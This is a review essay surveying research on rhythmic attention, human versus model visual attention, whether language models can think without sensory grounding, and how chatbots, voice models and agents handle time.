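Brookshire (2022) argued in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* that the usual statistics can find rhythms where none exist. Researchers typically plot accuracy against the delay after the flash, measure the strength of each frequency in the curve, and then randomly reassign the delays many times to see how strong each frequency would be by chance. But this shuffling destroys every pattern over time, not just rhythms. If a flash briefly distracts people, their accuracy may dip once and recover, and that single dip could pass the test as a rhythm. The curves are also short, which increases the risk.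 In the 2012 experiment they covered 0.85 seconds, fewer than four cycles at 4 hertz.

To measure the problem, Brookshire simulated experiments in which accuracy followed a random walk, drifting up and down in small random steps. A sound test should report a rhythm in about 5% of such experiments. The method from 2012 did so in 46%, and the one from 2013 in 84%. He proposed comparing the data with curves from a model in which each value depends partly on the one before:

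Xₜ = δ + φXₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here Xₜ is accuracy at delay t, δ is a constant, φ sets how strongly each value resembles the previous one, and εₜ is random noise. This test gave false alarms in 4% of the simulations, and another from climate science did so in 2%. Brookshire then applied both tests to data from four published studies. The studies had reported 11 rhythms in 23 curves, but neither test confirmed any of them.

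### The replies to Brookshire

Re, Tosato and colleagues, including Landau and Fries, wrote one of the replies, *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*. They accept that shuffling detects any pattern over time and that a further step is needed to show that the pattern is a rhythm, but they reject Brookshire's false-alarm rates. For each simulated experiment, Brookshire generated a single random walk and used it for every trial and every participant. The simulated participants therefore shared a pattern, which the test correctly detected. When Re and colleagues generated a new walk for each trial, the false-alarm rate fell to about 5%.

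That addresses the 46% figure but not the underlying worry. All participants in a real experiment see the same kind of flash, so their results could easily share a pattern that is not a rhythm, such as a dip and a recovery.

Re and colleagues make a better case against Brookshire's own tests. They simulated a 4-hertz rhythm at strengths similar to those in published studies, and both tests missed it more than half the time. *Towards improved methods for detecting behavioral rhythms* makes the same criticism and proposes another method. Brookshire himself found that his tests rarely detect weak or slow rhythms, so their failure to confirm the 11 published rhythms is only modest evidence against those rhythms. Fiebelkorn (2023), in *There Is More Evidence of Rhythmic Attention*, objects that behavioural studies are only part of the evidence. The recordings from patients seem harder to dismiss,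 because they link performance to brain activity as well as to the time since the cue.

Newer studies have not settled the matter. In *Robust evidence for theta-band rhythmicity in behavior across two dense-sampling datasets*, Xu, Badaya and colleagues (2026) used a version of Brookshire's test that analyses each person separately, so that rhythms that are out of step between people do not cancel out. They found rhythms of about 4 to 7 hertz in groups of 34 and 26 people. The evidence looks less robust than the title suggests. Accuracy showed a clear rhythm in the first group only when the instructions were difficult to follow, and in the second only in one of the easier conditions. The accuracy curves also covered only half a second, or two cycles at 4 hertz.

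Raposo and colleagues argue that attention has both a rhythm and a separate, irregular structure. They measured how quickly the resemblance between reaction times at neighbouring delays faded. It faded in 0.09 seconds when 14 people monitored two locations and in 0.16 seconds when they monitored four. This fading time did not correlate with the frequency of people's rhythms, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

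Other experiments have found little or no rhythm. In *Variability in the temporal dynamics of object-based attentional selection*, fewer than 12% of participants showed a rhythm at any of the frequencies tested between 4 and 10 hertz. The results for hearing are also uneven. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, Henry, Obleser and colleagues (2025) played 149 listeners a noise that pulsed three times a second and then became steady. The listeners' ability to detect a faint tone kept fluctuating after the pulses stopped, but the size of the fluctuation varied widely from person to person. The sound supplied the rhythm in that experiment, but *Mixed evidence for the rhythmicity of auditory perceptual judgements in humans* reports three experiments without such a prompt. Their effects appeared near 2, 6.5 and 3 hertz, each in a different measure or ear.

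Attention clearly varies from moment to moment, and some of that variation is probably rhythmic in some people and tasks. But the evidence that everyone samples the world at a steady 4 to 8 hertz is too weak for an engineer to treat that rate as a requirement for intelligence.

### Why people have a bottleneck

The limit on human attention may simply save resources. A person would need many more nerve fibres from the eyes and far more visual cortex to see a whole scene as sharply as its centre, and these would use more energy.

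Attention may also help an animal commit to one action, since it cannot look left and right at the same time. *Attentional sampling of visual and auditory objects* notes that the same brain network directs both attention and eye movements, and suggests that a theta rhythm may stop the two functions from interfering with each other. *No evidence for rhythmic sampling in inhibition of return* describes a theory in which the brain samples the attended place during one phase of each cycle and is more likely to move attention or the eyes elsewhere during the other. That paper's own results did not show the rhythm.

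If the bottleneck only saves resources, a machine with enough computing power could do without it. If it exists to coordinate action, any machine with one body has to make a similar choice, but not until it acts. A robot could analyse the images from all its cameras in full and still reach for one cup. Language models already work in roughly this way, since they weight all the earlier tokens in parallel and then write one new token.

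The experiments do not show which explanation is right for people. Attention remains limited when volunteers keep their eyes still and only have to press a button, which seems to count against the explanation based on action. But a brain that evolved to control one body may have the same limits even in tasks that do not require them.

### Comparing human gaze with a model's

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of attention directly in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, while others described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers also trained four models to write captions for the same two tasks. Two wrote with a transformer and two with an LSTM, an older kind of network. Each model divided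 a picture into 196 patches and gave every patch a weight as it wrote each word.

| | Match with human gaze, as a share of the match between two people | Patches that received attention, in effect | Similarity of attention in the two tasks (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18 to 26 | 0.66 |
| LSTM models | 81–89% | About 195 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Transformer models | 47–74% | 91 to 148 | 0.34–0.35 |

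The LSTM models look more human in the first column, but they spread their attention almost evenly over the picture. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may have helped their scores, because people's eyes wander while they work out what is in a scene, and an even spread covers some of the places they look. The transformers concentrated their attention more, but in places that matched people's gaze less well, and they changed it more between tasks than people did. Gaze patterns also differed a good deal from person to person, with an average correlation of only about 0.26 between two people. The transformers that wrote the captions were also larger than the LSTMs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network type.

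More capable models did not match human gaze more closely. The best LSTM model, with about 63 million parameters, matched it about as well as Molmo and Qwen3.5, two general-purpose models with 7 and 9 billion. Christian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which image-recognition models, as they became more accurate, relied less on the regions that people attend to.

### Models with a narrow, movable view

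Every model in that study processed all 196 patches at once. Other researchers have built models that work more like an eye. *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026) traces this idea to early networks such as the Recurrent Attention Model, which processed a picture in a series of "glimpses", each sharp in the middle and coarser further out. A recent system, EyeRobot, learns by trial and error where to look while a robot handles objects.

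*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a model that limits attention to a narrow view of the image. The model samples the image at several resolutions and uses a map of where to look to select which parts reach the attention step.

The clearest benefit of such designs is efficiency. If a model kept 49 of 196 patches, the number of pairs to compare would fall from 38,416 to 2,401, a sixteenfold reduction. According to *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer*, one such design, FLIP, is efficient at segmentation (outlining objects in an image) because it takes patches at several resolutions around each object. This efficiency is a good reason to use a narrow view on a robot with a small computer, but it does not show that a model needs a narrow view to be intelligent. A model that looks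 in the wrong place may also miss something it would have caught with a full view.

### Inheriting a bottleneck or choosing one

A brain emulation would inherit human attention along with the circuits that produce it. If the original person missed the second of two targets a quarter of a second apart, a faithful copy should often miss it too, with the gap measured in the emulation's simulated time. Builders could test the copy's accuracy by checking for this lapse, called the attentional blink. Removing it might help the emulation notice more targets but make it a less faithful copy.

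The designer of a new system can decide whether to include a bottleneck and where to put it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes two older designs that have one. In ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, information passes between specialised parts through small buffers. Soar, a related system, does much of its processing in parallel but makes its decisions one at a time.

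The choice could matter morally because of global workspace theory, which *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains. On this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for a workspace that can hold only a little at once. The workspace broadcasts the winning content to the rest of the system, including the parts for memory, language and action, and the theory links this broadcast to consciousness. Ordinary transformer attention does not obviously qualify as a workspace, because it has no stage with such limited capacity. But researchers have begun to add explicit workspaces to existing language models. If the theory is right and applies to machines, an engineer who adds a workspace to coordinate a system's parts might also give the system experiences.

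Critics doubt that a workspace is enough for consciousness. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Larissa Albantakis discusses a network that meets the theory's functional criteria with just two outer neurons connected to a small loop. Few people would believe that such a network feels anything. Supporters of the theory could accept that it does. If they say instead that a real workspace needs to be larger or richer, they have to explain how large or rich, and why.

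## Thinking without senses: language models trained on text

Human attention mostly selects among sights, sounds and bodily feelings. A language model trained only on text receives none of these. Many philosophers would say that thought depends on the senses, and that such a model therefore cannot think at all.

Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image. Aquinas held that everything in the intellect was first in the senses, and Hume held that simple ideas come from simple impressions. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) calls their shared view the sense-thought thesis. It holds that anyone who thinks must be able to sense or have been able to in the past, so a person who lost every sense could still think. Aristotle and Aquinas applied it only to humans, since they believed that angels think without senses. To cover AI, the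 thesis has to apply to every possible thinker, and Chalmers argues against this broader version.

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching one another. Avicenna argued that this man would be sure of his own existence although he perceived nothing, not even his body. A real counterexample to the thesis would be a thinker that had never had any senses. The floating man does not quite qualify, because he has working eyes and skin and might feel his heart beat.

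### The argument for pure thinkers

Chalmers calls such a being a pure thinker. It has never been able to sense, and it has no mental imagery. He counts bodily feelings as senses, so it cannot feel hunger or the position of a limb either. No known person fits this description. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child, but she could still touch, smell and taste. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no senses at all would never develop thought, so he argues only that a pure thinker is possible in principle:

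1. People can conceive of a pure thinker. They might imagine an AI with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.
2. Whatever people can conceive of is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. Nobody has found such a reason in this case.

If all three are true, a pure thinker is possible and the sense-thought thesis is false.

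The third premise needs the most defence, because thinking might have a hidden essence that involves sensing, just as water's turned out to be H₂O. If so, an AI without senses would only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a being that meets every condition in the ordinary concept of thinking really is thinking, and that even schminking would be almost as good.

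Some theories hold that thought depends on the senses, the body or the surroundings. Chalmers finds this plausible for some thoughts, but not for all. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz think that even people's mathematical concepts have a sensory basis. Chalmers answers that most of the evidence on mathematics is against this, and that we can learn little about other kinds of mind by studying people. Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can think about water without some connection to actual water. Chalmers agrees, but sees no reason why thinking about the number two should require a similar connection.

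The second premise is also open to doubt. Before modern chemistry, people could easily conceive of water without hydrogen, though such water is impossible. Chalmers allows for surprises of this kind, so his conclusion is provisional, and he says his arguments are far from conclusive.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not explain how a pure thinker would acquire its concepts. If Byrnes is right that the human cortex has to learn nearly everything from its input, a copy of a newborn's cortex with no input would learn nothing. Engineers would have to build in some concepts, or supply formal rules and let the system teach itself, as game-playing programs have done. Language models avoid this problem because they learn from text input.

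### What such a thinker would miss

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not think about everything. He compares it with a thinker that also lacks ordinary senses but can read and write, which is closer to a language model.

| Subject | Pure thinker | Pure thinker that reads and writes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, logic, cause and effect | Yes | Yes |
| Its own existence | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, or water | Only by description, as whatever has certain properties | Yes, through other people's words |
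| The colour red | Only as a position in an abstract structure | Partly, much as a knowledgeable colour-blind person might |
| Physical space | As mathematics | Mostly as mathematics |
| Riding a bicycle | In theory | In theory |

Language can help a reader think about things they have never perceived, because words have causes in the world. Obama did things, people who saw them wrote reports, and a reader of those reports can think about Obama himself. Most people who have thoughts about him got them this way. Reading helps less with the color red, because no description seems to convey how red looks.

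Chalmers uses these cases to answer a common argument that language models do not genuinely think, because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. Whether they lack senses depends on the definition. If any channel that brings in information from outside counts, text is a sense. And if pure thinkers are possible, genuine thought does not require senses. Chalmers does not conclude that language models think, since they might fail to for other reasons, such as a lack of consciousness or of any intention to communicate.

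In slides for a debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding. He thought the models of the time might do the first without the second. In his view, whether they "really" understood was partly a question about how to use the word.

### Words that lead only to other words

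On the opposing side, Harnad (1990) asks in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how symbols that a machine handles purely by their shapes could mean anything to the machine, and not just to the people who read its output. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells his best-known example, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters they look up leads only to more characters.

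A bigger dictionary would not help this learner, so Harnad's supporters are not impressed by the size of a language model's training data. Harnad thought a machine could overcome this problem, but only if its symbols were attached to sensory representations, so that it could pick out the things its words name.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) explains that once a learner has grounded enough words through the senses, definitions can supply the meanings of other words. A child who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. Harnad can therefore accept that nobody perceives justice or probability directly, as long as the definitions of such words eventually lead back to things people do perceive.

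In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains expressions but not the intentions behind them.

To illustrate, they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take that person's place. It handles small talk easily. When the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply worked before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon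 from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a stick is and cannot help.

Bender and Koller give a simpler version of the argument using computer code. They treat the meaning of a Java program as the function it computes from inputs to outputs. They then imagine a model trained on all the valid Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what any program does when it runs. The training data would contain programs but not their meanings, and the model was supposed to learn the relation between the two.

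The bear example no longer predicts how language models behave. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Any leading chatbot would now offer sensible advice. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, while a language model is trained on survival guides and thousands of descriptions of sticks. Text on that scale contains a great deal of information about how things in the world relate to one another, such as that orange lies between red and yellow, even though it doesn't show the colours themselves.

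Good advice does not refute Bender and Koller's underlying argument, though, because their claim concerns systems trained on text alone. Developers also reward today's models for useful answers, let them run the code they write, and often train them on images. Alternatively, a defender could say that a chatbot can give perfect advice about bears without knowing what a bear is, but the claim would then no longer predict that the chatbot will fail at anything. *Language writ large*, a later discussion of ChatGPT, takes a similar position. It maintains that such models have no sensorimotor grounding and suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints built into human language, which become visible at a large enough scale.

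### What blind people know about colour

Studies since the 1980s have found that blind people's judgements of which colours are similar often correlate well with those of sighted people, though blind people's judgements vary more from person to person. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, reviews this evidence that the philosopher John Locke was largely wrong to think a person blind from birth could never understand colour.

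In a 2021 study, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to name the usual colour of various objects. The sighted people agreed with one another more than the blind people did. The researchers also asked how likely it was that two objects of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same colour. Both groups did equally well on this question. They knew that two bananas or two fire engines probably match and that two pairs of trousers may not, and they gave similar reasons, such as how plants grow or what people need the object for.

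Answers about the color of polar bears illustrate how far this kind of reasoning can get without sight. Almost all the sighted participants said that white fur hides the bears in the snow, while some blind participants said that the bears are black so that they absorb heat in a cold climate. That explanation is sensible, and polar bears do have black skin, but anyone who had seen a photograph would know that they look white. Trott reports that blind and sighted people's answers about words such as "scaly" and "glimmer" were often indistinguishable.

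This is strong evidence that people can learn a great deal about one sense through the others and through conversation, but weaker evidence of what a machine with no senses could learn. A blind child can touch a banana, taste it and hear someone call it yellow, so in Harnad's terms she has plenty of grounded words to build on. Kim and her collaborator Marina Bedny also think that blind people fit what they hear into theories of why things look as they do, rather than only absorbing patterns in language. They doubted that the text-analysis programs of the time could do the same.

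Two other observations weaken the idea that people understand words by re-creating sensations. People with aphantasia, who cannot form mental pictures at will, still understand language. Ordinary speech is also very abstract. Trott cites an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that any five words have a 95% chance of including one at least as abstract as "freedom".

### How well models rate the senses

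Researchers have given language models the same word-rating tasks that psychologists give people. The largest such comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used about 4,400 words and two existing sets of human ratings. One set covered seven features that do not directly concern the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. The other measured how strongly people experience what each word refers to through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body.

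They tested four models, all now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. They compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, using the agreement between one person and another as the standard. The table gives the gap from that standard in standard deviations. Zero means the model agreed with a person as well as another person would, and a negative number means it agreed better.

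| Sense | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Feelings inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |

GPT-4 matched people on all seven non-sensory features, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. The other three models matched people on some non-sensory features but on none of the senses or kinds of movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, which would make it harder to learn from text.

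To find out whether images helped, Xu and colleagues used human ratings to measure how closely each feature is related to sight. The more closely a feature was related to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. Relation to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 features, but only 26% for Gemini's improvement on PaLM. They conclude that learning from images probably brought the models closer to people.

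The table gives some reasons for caution. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on images, came closer to people than Gemini did on every sense, including sight. The gap for taste almost vanished from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although taste ratings are almost unrelated to sight ratings and neither model can taste. OpenAI did much more than add images between the two models, and better learning from text may account for a good part of the gain. In an independent commentary, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that if language already carries a lot of sensory information, it is hard to separate what a model learns from words from what it learns from pictures. They suggest building models that also learn from sounds or smells, to find out which senses add anything.

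Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, improved a model's ratings of words without giving it any new sense. They started with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that can process images. Its ratings for sight were still unrelated to people's, with a correlation of −0.08. They then trained it on human ratings of 2,358 English words. Afterwards, its correlation with people's ratings was above 0.8 on seven of the eleven senses and movements. For touch, it rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

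Training on Dutch ratings also improved the model's ratings of English words, so it had learned more than the ratings of particular words. But when the team presented the training material as questions and answers instead, the score for touch reached only 0.53 and five of the eleven features did not improve. So the extra training may have partly taught the model how to use a rating scale. Either way, a poor score before training does not prove that a model lacks the information.

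### Newer models, asked more openly

In a rating task, a model is told which sense to consider and answers with a number. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, also gave a freer task to 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds: sensations and movements, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and plain word associations. Then they checked whether the models used each kind for the same words as people did.

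The best of the 21 models reached an average correlation of 0.38 with people, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.30. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. That is a demanding standard, because averaging over a group smooths out individual differences, but the gap is still very large. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned inner states less often. Their answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's, and larger models did no better. A second experiment with 235 other abstract words produced almost the same result, with a best score of 0.37.

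The newer models did well at rating words. Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people. Larger models did better. In two Gemma 3 models that the team examined more closely, ratings of sensory features remained far below the human level. For the 93 words used in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when answering freely.

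So the models have much of the information, but unless asked for it, they do not use it as people do. One possible reason is that they lack a body. Another is the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, because models without this training were moderately closer to people. Models that also learn from images still differed from people.

None of this shows that the models are less competent. Someone who hears "justice" and thinks of courts and laws, instead of how it feels to be cheated, may still reason well about justice. The gap would matter more to a designer who wanted a machine to respond to words as a person would, and it would be a failure in an emulation of a particular person.

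It also matters whether senses improve performance on tasks that are not about the senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* sensibly proposes comparing a model that learned from text alone with one that also had grounded input. If there is no measurable difference, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the task. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standard exams in 2023, the versions with and without images usually got the same or very similar scores. Chalmers also cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and others in which text-only models arranged colours and spatial directions in nearly the same pattern as models trained on images. He expects images to give no advantage if the text-only model gets the same information in words, though in practice nobody writes down everything in a picture.

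### Proofs and knots

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and computers checked many of the proofs. Chalmers thought a mind without senses would have the least trouble with mathematics. These systems had learned from the writing of people with senses, and most leading models also accept images, so they were not pure thinkers. But a proof consists entirely of symbols, and producing one doesn't require touch or smell.

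Benjamin Spiegel, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks that such successes leave out much of what general intelligence involves. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he argues that an AGI must also be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper because the game consists entirely of symbols, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. He concludes that physical tasks like these require an understanding of the world that people can't fully put into words.

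He suspects that language models work without that understanding. Anyone who knows the sizes of things can tell that a fridge does not fit inside an apple. A system that had read enough text could avoid saying that a fridge is in an apple by learning which words can appear on either side of "is in", with no idea of size. Some evidence of such shortcuts comes from a small network trained on Othello moves, which learned rules that usually predicted the state of the board but failed in some possible games.

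Spiegel thinks adding cameras and microphones to a language model would not be enough. Developers often train a separate component for each modality and then join them, which he thinks cuts connections that a mind needs. One picture can have many correct captions, and a person can carry out one instruction with many different movements, so he considers it a mistake to push each picture and its caption towards a single shared meaning. He also blames the separation for models' trouble with counting letters, since they cannot see the words they write. He would instead have one perception system handle text, images and video, and one action system handle writing, movement and the use of objects. The different modalities would then develop through the machine's interactions with its surroundings.

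Spiegel's essay claimed that models become more limited as tasks move further from their training data, and that they copy human concepts instead of learning to form new ones. The mathematics results count against the first claim, because a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades cannot have been in the training data. The proof might still combine familiar concepts in a new way, so the results do not show that the models invent concepts as people do.

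This evidence does not refute Spiegel's point about physical work, because the two sides have mostly studied different tasks. Proofs, exams and word ratings start and finish with symbols, so a machine's success at them does not show that it could untie a wet knot. Spiegel's examples all involve handling objects, so they do not show that a machine without a body would reason badly about law or number theory. How much each side's evidence counts depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave bodily skill out of their score, so a machine could pass their test without ever sweeping a floor, but it could not meet Spiegel's definition that way.

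Even on his definition, the machine would need some way to act on objects and perceive the results, but not a human body. He argues for embodiment but does not test the claim experimentally, and he does not compare a machine that learned through a body with one of equal size whose developers had joined separate modalities.

### Experience without sensation

A machine that thinks without senses might have no experience at all. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, distinguishes kinds of experience, such as seeing red, feeling sad, working on a hard problem and deciding to act. He thinks a system without senses or a body could in principle have the experience that goes with thought but not the other kinds. He found no strong evidence that the language models of the time were conscious.

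This depends on whether thinking has a feel of its own. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, sets out four positions:

- Thinking has no feel.
- It has one, but this consists entirely of sensations, such as inner speech and mental pictures.
- It has a feel beyond those sensations but can never occur without them.
- It has a feel that can occur with no sensations at all.

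The usual evidence for a distinctive feel comes from language. When two people hear the same English sentence and only one speaks English, the experience seems different for the one who understands it. This example supports the third position better than the fourth, because both people are still hearing something.

For the fourth position, Turner considers meditation. Some experienced meditators report a state of pure consciousness in which all sensations and thoughts disappear but awareness remains. Critics reply that meditators may misjudge their own minds, or that every experience depends on concepts the person brings to it. Even if the reports are accurate, a state with no content does not obviously count as thinking, so it may not show what thinking feels like. Turner therefore offers a more modest case, in which someone meditating or floating in a sensory deprivation tank is aware of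 a single thought and nothing else.

He then argues that if thought can feel like something without any sensation, consciousness does not require the brain to process signals from the senses. In that case, he argues, a conscious AI, if one is possible, would not need a body.

The first step is doubtful because a person in a tank may notice no sensations while their brain still receives signals from the heart, lungs and skin. Those signals could be keeping the person conscious without being felt. Turner relies on the principle that if one kind of experience can occur without another, it can also occur without the brain processes behind the other. This principle would be hard to test on a living person.

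A language model that accepts images makes the boundary even harder to draw. Both a photograph and a detailed description of it reach the model as numbers, and the model may process them in similar ways, so it would be strange if only the photograph could produce an experience of seeing. Chalmers considers three possibilities: neither input can produce sensory experience, both can, or only the image can because it plays a different role in the system. He tentatively favours the second. On that view, a model trained only on text might have something like sight when it processed a detailed enough description.

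If pure thinkers are possible and conscious, their experience might be very limited. Chalmers quotes the philosopher Catherine Wilson, who pictures a mind without a body as numb, feeling neither pain nor pleasure. Such a mind could not suffer as an injured animal does, but it might still want to finish a proof and be prevented from doing so. Philosophers disagree about whether that would harm a being that could not feel disappointed.

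## Update rates in chatbots, voice models and robots

How quickly a machine has to take in new information and respond depends mostly on its job. A person or machine can think about a half-written proof for an hour without the proof changing, but a conversation moves on within a second or so, and a cup that falls off a table hits the floor in less than half a second. Engineers now build chatbots, voice assistants and robots from similar kinds of neural network, but run them at very different rates.

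### What a chatbot does between messages

A standard chatbot computes nothing between messages. When a message arrives, the model processes it, writes a reply one token at a time and stops. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, call the idle periods the standby state and the working periods the active state. A user might take ten minutes to compose a short question or paste in a long report in a second, but the model receives only the tokens. It can't tell how much time has passed between messages unless the text contains a clue or the developer adds a timestamp.

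The model has slightly more to go on while it writes. If it produces tokens at a steady speed, then

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. Wang and colleagues propose that language models treat tokens as units of time in this way, an idea they call the Token-Time Hypothesis.

They tested it by showing six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asking which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. They told the models that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed. In some versions, they added token counts or timestamps. In the hardest versions, the timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time, so the correct answer was the shorter reply.

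| Models tested | No extra cue | Token counts | Timestamps that fit the length | Timestamps that contradict the length | Contradictory timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 67–80% | 93–99% | 77–81% | 27–48% | 13–16% |
| Large | 84–91% | 100% | 94–97% | 74–83% | 40–49% |
| Trained to reason at length | 88–92% | 100% | 99% | 98–99% | 94–99% |

When the cues conflicted, the small models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, because they often chose the longer text anyway. So models can connect length with duration, and those trained to reason are good at weighing conflicting evidence. But the models read both replies after someone else had generated them, and a person could do the same task with two printed transcripts and no watch, so the test could not show whether a model registers time as it passes.

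Wang and colleagues also added pleas such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to 2,017 questions. Replies were on average 10.6% shorter on common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter on school mathematics and 5.5% shorter on difficult science questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Five of the six models did slightly better on the science questions, but the largest gain was only about eight questions out of 198, so some of the improvement may be luck. The models may also have learned only that people in a hurry want short answers, which requires no sense of time.

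In a third test, a model searched an 8-by-8 grid for a hidden bomb while a timer counted down according to how much the model reasoned, for example by five seconds for every 500 tokens. Two of the four models reasoned more briefly as the deadline approached. However, the game showed the seconds remaining at every step, so the models didn't have to estimate the time themselves. All the models are now old, and newer ones might manage their time better, but they would still need an outside signal to know how long a user had been away.

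### How long an evening feels

People often misjudge time, so that a dull evening or a frightening moment seems longer than it is. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, tested whether language models share five of these illusions. They wrote 6,684 pairs of short stories in which two events lasted equally long and asked which had felt longer, either to the character or to the reader. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing chores or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. On questions of this kind, people picked the empty stretch as longer for the character in about 70% of their answers, and the models did so in 84% of theirs.

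The researchers gave the same sample of 250 hand-edited pairs to 60 people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People showed the expected illusion in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint. The models leaned the same way in all seven, but more strongly. They chose the answer predicted by psychology an average of 17 percentage points more often than people did.

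One possible reason is that the models' training data included the psychology research. One model, Qwen3-32B, mentioned research or a named theory in its written reasoning in 39% of cases, but it chose the predicted answer about as often in those cases as in the others. Bao and Srikumar suggest that a model may give the typical person's answer, whereas real people's answers reflect their own experience and some carelessness.

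The models predicted what a person would say about a described event. They did not experience its duration, so the test did not involve an internal clock, despite the paper's title, and a model with no sense of time could do well on it. The people were also judging stories, so their answers may partly reflect beliefs about boredom. If an engineer used a model in place of customers in a survey about waiting times, it would probably exaggerate how slow the wait felt.

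### Learning to wait for soup

Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, built a task in which time passes, but only in steps. In a simple kitchen game, an agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for it to become soup and carries the soup to a counter. The soup takes between 4 and 24 steps, depending on the version, but the oven has no visible timer. The agent takes one action per step and earns a point only for delivering the soup, so it gets no direct reward for keeping time.

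The team trained agents by trial and error with three kinds of network: one with no memory of earlier steps, an LSTM, and a CTRNN, which is a memory network loosely based on how neurons behave. The agents without memory kept trying the oven until it opened, which works well because failed attempts carry no penalty. Agents with enough memory waited before trying, and they waited longer when the soup took longer to cook, although few matched the cooking time exactly. Their movements while waiting varied with their starting position, which suggests that they were not just timing the wait with a fixed sequence of movements.

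In another version, the agent had to take soup to one counter after a short cooking time and to another after a long one. LSTM agents with larger memories learned the rule in 98 to 100% of the runs in which they delivered soup, and agents without memory learned it in 8% of such runs. When Pednekar and colleagues tested cooking times in between, the successful agents' choices shifted gradually from "short" to "long", as people's do.

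The agents' timing differed from people's in its details. If the short time were 3 steps and the long one 24, a person would switch from "short" to "long" at around 12 steps, judging by 148 earlier experiments. That is a little below the average of 13.5. The agents tended to switch at 10 or earlier, closer to the geometric mean of the two times (√(3 × 24), or about 8.5). People's errors also grow in proportion to the interval, so someone who is typically off by a second over ten seconds would be off by about a minute over ten minutes. No type of agent fully reproduced this pattern.

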